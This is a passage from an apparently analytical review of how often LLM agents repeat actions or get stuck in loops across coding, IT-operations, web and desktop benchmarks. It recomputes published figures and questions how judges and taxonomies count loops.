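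Taken at face value, the figures imply that looping depends on more than general ability. They show Claude Sonnet 4 getting stuck about 20 times as often as Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the same company and year. Sonnet 4 also got stuck more often than Qwen3 32B, although it solved 17.6% of the tasks and Qwen3 solved only 3.4%.

Sonnet 4's loops probably differed from the failed edits in *SWE-agent*. In their text, Deng and colleagues attribute 17.0% of Sonnet 4's failures to "endless file reading", which they define as a loop of reading files and searching for keywords that never leads to a change in the code. Their table has no column for file reading, so "stuck in loop" most likely covers these runs. An agent that keeps opening new files can behave this way without repeating any action exactly.

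The low figures for other models are less reliable, because the judge could choose only one label. An agent that spends its last 20 turns sending the same badly formed edit is stuck in a loop, but it is also misusing a tool, so the judge could label the run "tool use" instead. The judge gave that label to all 220 of GPT-4o's runs without a submission and to 380 of GPT-5's 394. If a quarter of those 380 runs also contained a loop, the share of all GPT-5's failed runs attributed to loops would rise from 0.7% to about 18%, close to Sonnet 4's. Repeated reading can also fill the context window, in which case the judge might choose "long context", the label it gave to 171 of Sonnet 4's runs.

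With a 20-turn window, the judge would miss a loop that ended before the window began. It also could not detect that a file opened in turn 45 was one the agent had already read in turn 10.

The paper's figures don't fully agree with each other either. The text gives context overflow as 35.6% of Sonnet 4's failures, but 171 of 533 is 32.1%. The failure totals are a bigger problem. GPT-4o solved 4.9% of the 731 tasks, which leaves about 695 failures, yet its row adds up to 789, more than the number of tasks. Opus 4.1's row has 689 failures and Sonnet 4's has 533, but their success rates imply about 565 and 602. Only GPT-5's total matches its success rate. With 602 failures, Sonnet 4's loop share would be about 17% instead of 19%, which wouldn't change the ranking but shows that the percentages aren't accurate to a decimal place.

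Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under the $2 spending limit, compared with 42.7% of the same tasks in the paper's main results. Many of the failed runs in the analysis might therefore have succeeded with more money, and some of the 101 agents labelled as stuck might have started editing a few turns later.

### Loops on release-sized tasks

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on still larger tasks. In each of the 48 tasks, the agent must take a Python project from one release to the next, working from the release notes. The reference solutions change 21 files on average. SWE-agent could call the model up to 100 times per run, twice the turn limit in *SWE-Bench Pro*.

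GPT-5 mini gave each unsolved SWE-agent run a primary label, with "stuck in loop" among the options. Among OpenAI's models, the older o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o looped or stopped early more often than the GPT-5 models. GPT-5 rarely failed because of syntax or tools, and more than 60% of its failures came from misreading the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 often got stuck in loops or failed while carrying out its actions. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b mostly wrote incorrect code, while GLM-4.5's failures were spread across the labels.

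These results conflict with *SWE-Bench Pro* on two models. GPT-4o had no loops in Deng and colleagues' table, but Le and colleagues list it among the models that looped more. Tool use caused most of GPT-5's failures in one study but very few in the other. Both studies used SWE-agent, but their tasks, judges, labels and limits differed. The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's zero is that its loops were labeled "tool use", although longer runs on harder tasks may also have given it more chances to get stuck.

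DeepSeek-R1's loops may be related to an earlier observation by Liu and colleagues. When they ran an R1 model on SWE-bench Verified, many runs ended early because the model did not write its replies in the required format. A model with this weakness could fail quickly in a strict harness and loop in one that repeatedly prompts it to retry. Neither study tested this explanation.

Le and colleagues describe their labels as qualitative and have not yet checked them against human judgement. The samples are also small. DeepSeek-R1 failed 44 of the 48 tasks in SWE-agent, so a single run shifts its loop share by more than two percentage points. The choice of harness may matter as much as sample size. GLM-5, a newer model, solved 37.5% of the tasks in SWE-agent but 8.3% in OpenHands, and the judge read only the SWE-agent runs.

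Le and colleagues describe the failures of named models only for models from 2024 and 2025. They also report that GPT-5.4, from 2026, solved 25% of the tasks, but a success rate doesn't measure how often a model loops.

### Correct solutions among the failures

All three sets of judge labels come from runs that failed the hidden tests, but those tests are sometimes wrong. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem but uses another name fails.

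Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding written requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's success rate dropped from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but some of it may have occurred because the agents had less information about what to build. Either way, the wording of a task can greatly change which runs count as failures.

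When correct solutions are wrongly rejected, loops usually make up a smaller share of reported failures than of real ones. Suppose 100 runs are marked as failures, 20 of them because of loops, and 25 of the other 80 are actually correct. Loops then account for 20% of the reported failures but about 27% of the 75 real ones.

The distortion also grows as models improve. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 have tests that reject every correct solution. A weak model fails 250 tasks and a strong one fails 100, and both totals include the 50 faulty tasks, which both models solve correctly and without looping. If each model loops in 20% of its real failures, the weak model loops in 40 of its 250 failed runs (16%) and the strong one in 10 of its 100 (10%). The strong model then appears less prone to looping when it fails, although both loop in the same share of real failures.

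Faulty tasks can also produce loops. If the task description is misleading or the project won't run, the agent may keep retrying commands that could never work. A judge would label that run as a loop, and another model might well get stuck in the same place. Mistakes in the hidden tests can't confuse the agent during the run because it doesn't see them.

A count over all runs avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues found that 51.7% of runs contained a failed edit, a figure that doesn't depend on the hidden tests because the linter decides which edits fail. Their 23.4% figure for edit loops does depend on the hidden tests, as do the loop shares from *SWE-Bench Pro* and *SWE-EVO*.

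## From 2025: failure taxonomies for multi-agent systems count repeated steps

In the SWE-bench studies, a judge gave each failed run one label, so a loop could go unreported if the run also had another problem. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) allows several labels per run, and one of its 14 labels is "step repetition". Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Other researchers have since applied it to single agents and found repetition in most successful runs of some models.

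### Building the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues started by reading trajectories, without a list of errors decided in advance. They collected more than 150 from five systems:

| System | How the agents divide the work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Agents play roles in a software company, arranged like an assembly line | Writing programs |
| ChatDev | Agents play company roles in phases such as design, coding and testing | Writing programs |
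| HyperAgent | A planner directs agents that navigate, edit and run code | SWE-bench Lite |
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs agents for apps such as Gmail and Spotify | Tasks that involve several apps |
| AG2 | Developers choose the arrangement (AG2 is a general framework) | Maths problems |

The annotators noted what went wrong in each trajectory and compared new problems with earlier ones. They continued until they found no new problems, which took each of them over 20 hours, and then grouped the problems into failure modes.

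To test whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way, three annotators independently labelled five trajectories. They marked each failure mode as present or absent and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who nearly always answer "absent" will often agree. If they agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

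Agreement between the annotators (kappa) was 0.24 in the first round. They rewrote, split, merged and deleted definitions, tested them on other trajectories and eventually reached 0.88. That figure covers all the failure modes together, so agreement on step repetition alone could be higher or lower.

The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and checking the result. Cemri and colleagues put step repetition in the design group, along with ignoring the task description and not knowing when to stop. They expect that better models alone won't remove the failures in their taxonomy.

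MAST defines step repetition as needlessly redoing completed steps. The definition sets no minimum number of repeats and doesn't require identical actions or observations. Taken literally, it also excludes the most familiar loop on SWE-bench, in which an agent keeps retrying a failed edit, because the agent has not completed that step. Later users of MAST have interpreted the label more broadly, as repeating earlier steps without progress or as looping in general.

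The trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines of text, so the researchers also built an LLM judge with OpenAI's o1 model. Its kappa with the expert labels was 0.77, again over all modes. The NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled trajectories from seven systems. The two added systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, are general-purpose assistants.

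### A share of labels

The reported share of step repetition changed as the paper developed. A diagram in the April 2025 version shows percentages that differ from the main results and are apparently older.

| Source of the figures | Runs | Step repetition | All design failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older figures in the April 2025 version | Not stated | 11.5% | 37.2% |
| Main results, April 2025 | More than 200 | 17.1% | 41.8% |
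| October 2025 version | More than 1,600 | 15.7% | 44.2% |

The differences have caused some confusion. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on the work of multi-agent systems, leaves out the frequencies of individual MAST modes to avoid mixing revisions.

In each version, the percentages for the 14 modes add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all failure labels. A 15.7% share doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs contained a loop.

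The April figures suggest that about half of the runs contained repeated steps, although step repetition accounts for only 17.1% of the labels. All 14 percentages fit a total of 601 labels, with 103 for step repetition. If each mode counts at most once per run, as the present-or-absent labelling implies, 103 of the 200 or so runs contained repeated steps. This estimate is rough because the paper gives the number of runs as "200+" and the 601 is inferred from rounded percentages.

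By the same method, the older percentages fit 44 repetition labels out of 382. The researchers must have relabelled or replaced some runs, because one failure mode has a single label in the newer set, while every mode had at least six in the older one. The rise to 17.1% therefore doesn't show that agents had started repeating themselves more.

Repetition's share of failure labels also depends on how many other things go wrong. Two models on IT operations tasks averaged 2.6 and 5.3 failure modes per failed run. If both repeated steps in every failed run, repetition would make up 38% of the first model's labels and 19% of the second's. The second model would appear less prone to loops only because its failed runs had more failures of other kinds.

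### Repetition within one agent and between agents

Some of the repetition in MAST requires at least two agents. In an AppWorld example from Cemri and colleagues, a supervisor and an agent responsible for a phone app repeatedly failed to log in until the task failed. Both agents contributed to the loop, because the phone agent had the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask for it.

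A loop can also involve more than one agent. If a coding agent keeps sending the same faulty program to a reviewing agent and getting the same objection, the system is looping even though its record alternates between two different actions. The agents could miss the loop if the harness gives each one a fresh context every round.

Other repetition, such as repeating a search or resending a failed command, requires only one agent. The MAST percentage combines both kinds, so it doesn't show how much repetition comes from splitting work among agents.

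*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for teams whose agents work for different people and keep their information private. It has no equivalent of step repetition, on the grounds that this failure requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. That may be reasonable for steps that belong to the whole team, since there is no common record of them. But an agent with a private context can still repeat its own actions, and tests of MAST on a single agent found plenty of repetition.

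### One agent on IT operations tasks

ITBench tests agents on the work of IT departments. In its reliability tasks, an agent has to find the cause of an outage from alerts, logs and measurements. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent built with Codex, OpenAI's open-source harness for coding agents. They compared three models in the same agent.

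*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) had reported MAST counts for the same models a month earlier. The two publications share several researchers and probably many of the same runs. Jha and colleagues tested 35 outages three times each, for a total of 105 runs, and Sebin and colleagues list the same number for two of the three models. The publications therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

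| Model | Runs | Average share of true causes found | Failure modes per failed run | Reported step repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 36 instances; 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Over 90% of successful runs |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 86 instances |

Sebin and colleagues reported the run totals, the causes found, the failure modes per run and the repetition figure for Kimi-K2. Jha and colleagues reported the other repetition figures and found that step repetition was the most common failure for all three models.

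Gemini's count of 36 is inconsistent with its reported repetition rates. If 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed runs contained repetition, the total for 100 runs must be between 59 and 71, however many succeeded. The count presumably covers fewer runs or uses a different counting rule. GPT-OSS-120B probably repeated itself more than Gemini, but the counts of 86 and 36 can't safely be converted into loop rates of 82% and 36%.

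In Jha and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 3,800 tokens per run, compared with 21,200 for Gemini, excluding hidden reasoning, so longer runs don't explain its higher count. Since both models ran in the same agent, the difference suggests that repetition depends heavily on the model, although MAST classifies it under system design.

Jha and colleagues also report an overall breakdown of failures in what they describe as their own trajectories, where step repetition accounts for 15.7% and design failures for 44.2%. These percentages match the October 2025 version of MAST, so they almost certainly come from Cemri and colleagues' data rather than a second measurement. They therefore can't support Jha and colleagues' claim that a better design would eliminate 44.2% of the failures in their own agent.

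Their separate count of duplicate tool calls does appear to be original. About 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's calls duplicated an earlier one. This is consistent with most of its runs being labeled as repetitive, because a single repeated step can be enough for the label.

### Does repetition cause failure?

Jha and colleagues note that each duplicate call uses part of the context window without advancing the investigation, which leaves less space for new evidence. They found that most of the duplicates were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting the arguments. An agent that keeps repeating calls has fewer chances to find the cause of an outage.

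The comparison between models fits that account but doesn't establish it. GPT-OSS-120B repeated steps most often and found the fewest causes, but it also had more of almost every other failure. In 94% of its runs, its actions didn't match its reasoning. With only three models, we can't tell how much repetition contributed.

Repetition may instead be a symptom of another problem. In the October version of MAST, step repetition correlated with not knowing when to stop (0.55), as one would expect if agents redo finished work because they don't recognize that it is finished. Agents could also repeat steps because they have lost context. Sebin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini in none. If an agent repeats a call to recover a lost result, removing the call would leave it without that result.

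Task difficulty can also cause both repetition and failure. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, 20% of the easy runs contain repetition and 10% fail, while 80% of the hard runs contain repetition and 70% fail. If repetition has no effect on success within either group, 58% of the runs with repetition still fail, compared with 22% of the others, only because most of the repetition occurs on hard tasks.

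Comparing the failure rates of looping and loop-free runs, as Chen and colleagues also do in *DeLoop*, can't show that looping causes failure unless task difficulty is held constant. ITBench has repeated runs of each outage, so researchers could compare runs of the same task, but the published figures pool all the tasks for each model.

Sebin and colleagues call step repetition "non-fatal" because it is so common in successful runs. They say an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Repetition was less common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, and they suggest that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat its checks enough.

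The evidence for that last suggestion is weak. Sebin and colleagues don't say how many of Gemini's 100 runs succeeded. If about 75 did, which would roughly fit its average score, chance would produce a gap as large as 71% versus 59% about a quarter of the time. Failed runs may also contain less repetition because the agent stopped early. Sebin and colleagues report that Gemini often ended an investigation before checking its conclusion.

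Checking whether a service is recovering doesn't seem to explain the repeated steps either. According to the instructions in Jha and colleagues' paper, the agent investigates saved, read-only data from a past outage, so the service can't recover during the run, and the same query over the same period returns the same measurements. An agent could still have a good reason to look at old data again, such as testing a new theory. Jha and colleagues considered this and found no evidence of useful re-analysis in their trajectories, though elsewhere in the paper they suggest that some step repetition may be a natural part of exploration.

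Both statements could be true if they concern different behaviour. The duplicate count covers repeated tool calls, whereas step repetition also covers differently worded steps with the same purpose. Step repetition may also include reasonable rechecks that the duplicate count misses.

Incorrect verification, where an agent wrongly confirms its own answer, distinguishes failed runs from successful ones much better than the presence of any repetition does. Jha and colleagues found it in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The rates were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

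Long loops may still be harmful. Like the loop rate in *DeLoop*, the MAST label records only whether repetition occurred. One repeat is common in a long investigation, so the label will appear in many successful runs. To test whether loops cause failure, researchers would need to know how many steps each run wasted and what the agent could have done with them. Current evidence suggests that a little repetition often does no visible damage, but a loop that uses most of the budget leaves the agent little chance to finish.

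Some serious loops may also fall under another label. Sebin and colleagues describe Kimi-K2 abandoning an investigation after a minor tool error and repeatedly debugging its own scripts instead. They classify this as task derailment, which occurred in roughly a quarter of its failed runs. Those runs may also be labeled as step repetition, but a count of repeated steps alone wouldn't show that the model had abandoned its original task to fix its scripts.

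### Repetition in other taxonomies

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers covering 19 benchmarks. They listed more than 60 categories of error and grouped them into six clusters. Repetition is not a cluster of its own, but it appears in their account of several otherwise unrelated studies:

| Study | Form of repetition | Cluster |
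|---|---|---|
| ToolScan | Redundant calls to a tool, one of seven error types | Tool use |
| A taxonomy for testing web service tools | Unproductive recursive calls, listed with choosing the wrong tool | Tool use |
| A test of web agents with long histories | Agents lose sight of the goal and get stuck in loops | Long tasks |
| LoCoBench-Agent | Coding agents reread files and repeat failed calls | Long tasks |

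MAST is also among the 27 papers, which brings the number to at least five. Albayaydh and colleagues place it in a cluster on coordination between agents and describe its three groups without mentioning step repetition. They use the April 2025 percentages for the size of those groups, although the October version had been out for months.

Researchers working on different kinds of agents have found repetition often enough to name it, but they disagree about how to classify it. The tool-use taxonomies treat a repeated call as a mistake in choosing or forming that call, while the studies of long tasks treat it as a consequence of a growing history. In the test of web agents, success fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. Albayaydh and colleagues attribute the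 drop mainly to agents losing track of their goals and getting stuck in repetitive loops.

The review can't show what proportion of agent studies find loops. It is a narrative synthesis that did not follow a formal protocol for systematic reviews, and it included papers partly because they analysed errors. A study that recorded only success rates would have been excluded, however often its agents looped.

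## 2025 and 2026: repeated clicks, scrolls and page visits in web and desktop agents

Most counts of repeated steps in multi-agent systems come from LLM judges, but web agents also have a large set of human labels. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks for *AgentRewardBench*. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the runs and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions that made no progress towards the goal. Repeatedly clicking a disabled button would count as a loop.

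### Loops in about half of the runs

The agents used four models, all since superseded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL were leading open models. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena and three other benchmarks. In AssistantBench, agents start from a search engine and visit real websites. WorkArena has basic tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and WorkArena++ combines such tasks into longer ones.

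Lù and colleagues used the labels to test LLM judges and did not report how many runs looped. Their scores for the judges contain enough information to calculate it, though. A judge's recall is the share of the repetitive runs, according to the experts, that the judge also flagged. On WebArena, the judges' recall figures include 88.6%, 93.9% and 11.4%, which correspond to 101, 107 and 13 out of 114 runs. All nine judge set-ups fit a total of 114, and the same method works for the other benchmarks. It covers the 1,106 runs in the test set:

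| Benchmark | Runs | Successful, according to experts | With a loop, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 7% | 50 (46%) |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 29% | 126 (46%) |
| WebArena | 310 | 38% | 114 (37%) |
| WorkArena | 64 | 58% | 22 (34%) |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 15% | 272 (78%) |
| All | 1,106 | 27% | 584 (53%) |

Task difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences in how often agents looped. Agents succeeded least often on AssistantBench but looped far less there than on WorkArena++. Perhaps an agent on the open web can always try another site, while an agent in an office system has few other ways to complete a task. Loops were common in failed runs on WorkArena++. At least 220 of the 296 failed runs (74%) contained a loop, even if all 52 successful runs did too.

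These figures can't be split by model because the four tables in the paper's appendix, one for each agent, all repeat the combined results. The label doesn't distinguish a short detour from a loop that used up the whole run. A second reviewer checked GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases, but the paper includes no such figure for repetition.

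The harness settings may have made loops more likely. Lù and colleagues turned off the options for past error logs, earlier thoughts and memory, any of which might have helped an agent recognize that it had already tried something. They did not test other settings.

### How the judge changes the count

A judge's precision is the share of the runs it flagged that the experts also labelled repetitive. Together with recall, it gives the number of runs that the judge would report as looping:

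runs flagged = (recall × 584) / precision

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | | 53% |
| GPT-4o with page text | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with page text | 82.8% | 94.9% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with page text | 88.1% | 72.6% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini with page text | 78.6% | 46.4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini with screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% | 11% |

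Each judge received the same question about the same runs, along with the agent's actions and reasoning and the final page as either text or a screenshot. Yet the loop rate ranges from 11% to 64% across judges, a wider gap than most of the differences between agents in studies that rely on a judge.

GPT-4o mini, the smallest judge, found 59.1% of the repetitive runs without the final page in either form, compared with 18.5% when it had the screenshot. Most loops should be visible in the list of actions, so the final page adds little and may distract a weak judge.

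The larger judges were better at spotting loops than at judging success. GPT-4o with page text missed only 18 of the 584 repetitive runs, but it also flagged 138 runs that the experts had not labelled repetitive. Loop rates from a strong judge are therefore probably somewhat too high, and those from a weak judge could be far too low. Le and colleagues also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, as the judge in *SWE-EVO*, though it is newer and may not miss as many loops.

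### Steps that repeat the previous action

Counting repeated actions shows how much of a run the agent spent repeating itself, which a single label for the whole run doesn't. Shahnovsky and Dror counted how often GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, exactly repeated its previous action across all 812 WebArena tasks. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) made a similar count on OSWorld with three small open-weight models.

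| Agent | Benchmark | Steps that repeat the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step at a time | WebArena | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full plan first | WebArena | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OSWorld | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | OSWorld | 29.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | OSWorld | 7.1% |

None of these was a frontier model when the studies appeared in 2026.

Shahnovsky and Dror report the first two figures as "repetitiveness rates" of 79% and 81%, which are the shares of actions that were not repeats.

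The second agent writes a numbered plan before it acts and sees the plan again at every step. It repeated a slightly smaller share of its actions than the ordinary agent, but its runs averaged 20.2 steps compared with 15.0. Multiplying the average share by the average run length gives roughly 3.8 repeated actions per run for the planning agent and 3.2 for the ordinary one. Planning therefore probably didn't reduce the number of repeats per run.

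Both WebArena figures may be too high. If Shahnovsky and Dror always counted both clicks of a repeated pair, as they do in their worked example, and most repeats came in pairs, the correct share would be closer to 11% than to 21%. But they also write that an agent that repeats every step would score 0.5, which fits counting only the second click of each pair.

The study can't show whether agents that repeat more also succeed less, because its success rates contradict each other. The two agents' overall rates are 38% and 36%, but neither agent exceeds 13% on any of the five kinds of website.

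In the OSWorld results, the two Qwen models repeated the previous action more than four times as often as OpenCUA-7B. Lee and Choi ran OpenCUA with greedy decoding and the Qwen models at a temperature of 0.7. If greedy decoding were the main cause of repetition, as Yao and colleagues suspected in 2022, one would expect OpenCUA to repeat actions more often. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect of decoding within a single model. OpenCUA also wasn't more successful. It more often stopped early and marked an unfinished task as done, which left fewer steps in which it could repeat an action.

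Neither count considers what the agent saw, so both include useful scrolling down a long page.

### Scrolling without finding anything

Scrolling can also become a loop, and with a much stronger model it was the most common one. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was recent but no longer the newest, on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They had people review the runs that the automatic evaluator had failed. In the setting with the best results, the reviewers found that 12 of these runs had in fact succeeded. They then gave each of the remaining 102 failures one main label:

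| Label | What the agent did | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolled up and down without finding new evidence or changing strategy | 32 (31.4%) |
| Exact action repetition | Repeated the same action in the same state | 7 (6.9%) |
| Click without state change | Clicked without effect and did not correct it | 4 (3.9%) |
| Search repetition | Repeated or reworded a search without getting closer to an answer | 3 (2.9%) |
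| Navigation loop | Kept moving between pages without keeping its progress | 2 (2.0%) |

Loops made up 44 of the 102 failures (43%), leaving out the clicks without effect, which need not involve repetition. That is 27% of all 165 runs, not counting any loops in successful runs. Only GPT-5.5 in this one setting has these labels, so they can't show whether other models get stuck in different ways.

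Because the scrolling alternates between up and down, a count of consecutive repeats would miss most of these loops. Chen and colleagues' rule would catch a second scroll down if it produced the same view as the first. Gan and colleagues' own definition of exact repetition would arguably cover this case too, since the agent is taking the same action in the same state. The boundary between the two labels is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

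Each label describes the first error that seriously reduced the agent's chances, so an agent that opened the wrong report and then scrolled through it until the end could receive a different label, with the scrolling mentioned only in the reviewer's notes. Another 13 runs ran out of steps before the agent reached the right page, and some of those may also have included loops. The share of failures that contained a loop is therefore more likely to be above 43% than below it.

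The agent spent many runs scrolling to no effect. Forgetting does not obviously explain this, because the agent's input included its action history and the harness added a written memory. After every action, the model compared what it had intended with what had happened, then used the last five actions to update its notes on verified facts, obstacles and next steps. In most tasks it also had a short guide describing a route through the website.

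Gan and colleagues did not label GPT-5.5's failures without the memory, so they can't show whether the memory reduced looping. The memory was also sometimes wrong, and in seven of the failed runs it recorded the task as 100% complete.

The results with guides suggest that agents scroll and explore unproductively when they don't know where something is. With 25 steps available, GPT-5.5 solved 20 tasks only when it had a guide. On those tasks, the number of runs that reached the step limit fell from seven to one, and the average run fell from 15.0 actions to 8.9. One guide, for example, gave the exact route to a sales report, so the agent did not have to look for it. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, however, because it includes only tasks on which the guide turned a failure into a success. On 14 other tasks, the agent succeeded only without a guide.

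### Clicks that change nothing

Clicks without effect were much more common with a small model on live websites. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on web tasks to produce BrowserForge-4B. They tested it on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and sorted a sample of 100 runs by outcome. In 29, the agent clicked the same coordinates at least four times while the page stayed the same.

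Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agent missing its target and failing to detect that the click did nothing. They describe the problem as a lack of feedback rather than skill. This is plausible, since BrowserForge-4B works only from screenshots and has to choose a point on the screen. But they did not test whether clearer feedback would end the loops or whether the model looped less before its training.

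The GPT-5.5 agent on WebArena-Lite selected numbered elements from a simplified version of the page, so it couldn't miss a button by a few pixels. Only 11 of its 102 failures were exact repeats or clicks without effect. The gap between the two studies therefore reflects differences in how the agents click, as well as in the strength of their models, the websites and the counting rules.

Shahnovsky and Dror found cases in which GPT-4o-mini selected the correct element but the action failed for no visible reason. Sometimes the action succeeded after one or two retries. In other cases, the agent kept trying until WebArena's stop rule ended the run. An agent that has seen a retry work has some reason to try again, and it may not be able to tell from the unchanged page when to stop.

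Some repeated failures came from incorrectly formatted commands. WebArena's harness accepts "scroll [down]" but not "scroll [direction=down]". When GPT-4o-mini wrote the second form, the harness recorded no action, and the page didn't move. From the page alone, a failed command would be hard to distinguish from a scroll that had reached the bottom.

Lee and Choi give two similar examples from the desktop. In one, an agent repeatedly tried to turn on a toggle switch. In the other, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V to paste a web address although the clipboard was empty. The second agent needed to type the address instead, so greater accuracy wouldn't have helped.

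Tang and colleagues' rule requires identical coordinates, so their 29% figure probably misses runs in which the agent kept adjusting where it clicked, as GPT-4V did in the original OSWorld tests. The loop detector in *CANDID* allows a margin around the target so that slightly different clicks can match.

### Going back, and pages that block the agent

Tang and colleagues found two other common patterns in the same 100 runs. In 22, BrowserForge-4B went back to a previous page at least three times, often while also scrolling. Another 20 ended with five or more scrolls in a row. Together with the click loops, these make up the 71% of runs they describe as unproductive repetition.

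| Outcome for BrowserForge-4B | Share of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Same point clicked four or more times, page unchanged | 29% |
| Three or more returns to a previous page | 22% |
| Five or more scrolls in a row at the end | 20% |
| Task completed | 11% |
| Access blocked | 9% |
| Step limit of 30 reached without any of these patterns | 8% |
| No action | 1% |

The 71% is a less reliable loop rate than the 29% because only the click rule requires an unchanged page. A person comparing three products might return to the search results three times, and a reader may need five scrolls to reach the end of an article. Some of the 42 runs flagged for repeated page visits or scrolls were probably real loops, but the thresholds can't separate them from ordinary browsing.

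The table also conflicts with the model's success rate. An automatic judge rated BrowserForge-4B successful on 33.3% of the 300 tasks, so a random sample of 100 runs should contain about 33 successes, but the table has only 11 completed tasks. Some successful runs may have been counted under a loop pattern, because a priority rule assigned each run to one category. Or the judge may have accepted runs that the agent never formally finished. In either case, the 71% probably includes several successful runs and shouldn't be read as the share of failures caused by loops.

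The human reviewers found only two navigation loops in GPT-5.5's 102 failures, far fewer than Tang and colleagues counted, but they used a narrower definition. They labelled a navigation loop only when the agent kept losing its progress, whereas Tang and colleagues counted every run with three returns that wasn't already in a higher-priority category.

Blocked pages are a separate problem on live websites. In 9 of the 100 runs, the agent's reasoning mentioned denied access, a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier. Tang and colleagues note that the agent recognized the block but could do nothing about it. Retries on such a page are likely to fail, so loops could easily occur there. Because the study's categories don't overlap, it doesn't show in how many of these nine runs the agent kept retrying.

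Before running their tests, Lù and colleagues replaced AssistantBench's default search engine with DuckDuckGo because the default one blocked automated browsers, which made the tasks impossible. Without that change, the agents might have repeated many actions for reasons that had little to do with the models.

### More steps and longer histories

Lee and Choi tested whether more steps or a longer history would help, as they should if agents loop because they have too little time or can't see what they have already done. They ran two small models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B, on OSWorld. They first compared budgets of 15, 50 and 100 steps while showing the agent four earlier screenshots and its responses to them. They then fixed the budget at 50 steps and compared histories of zero, one and four screenshots.

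Loops and false claims of success were the main failures in nearly every setting. Qwen looped more than OpenCUA, which more often stopped too soon. Few runs reached the step limit without looping, except when the limit was 15 steps. With more steps or more history, fewer runs reached the limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task done. Lee and Choi conclude that the extra steps and history mainly replaced one kind of failure with another.

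The success rates in their main tests, averaged over five trials with four screenshots of history, agree with this:

| Small local model | Success with 50 steps | Success with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 27.2% | 26.1% |

Doubling the budget made almost no difference, as one would expect if most of the unfinished runs were stuck rather than short of time.

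The weak effect of history is more surprising. With no history, an agent whose click has no effect receives the same input as before, so it can't tell that it already clicked. Even one earlier screenshot and response should be enough to show this. Since loops remained common with four of each, these models must often have repeated an action whose earlier failure was visible in their input. Extra history also hadn't helped GPT-4V on OSWorld when it, like these models, saw only plain screenshots.

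GPT-5.5 didn't gain much from extra steps on WebArena-Lite either. With the memory but no guides, it solved 58 of the 165 tasks on a 15-step budget and 57 on a 25-step budget. With guides, it solved 61 and 63. Gan and colleagues caution against comparing the two budgets directly. They also ran each task only once per setting, so small differences mean little.

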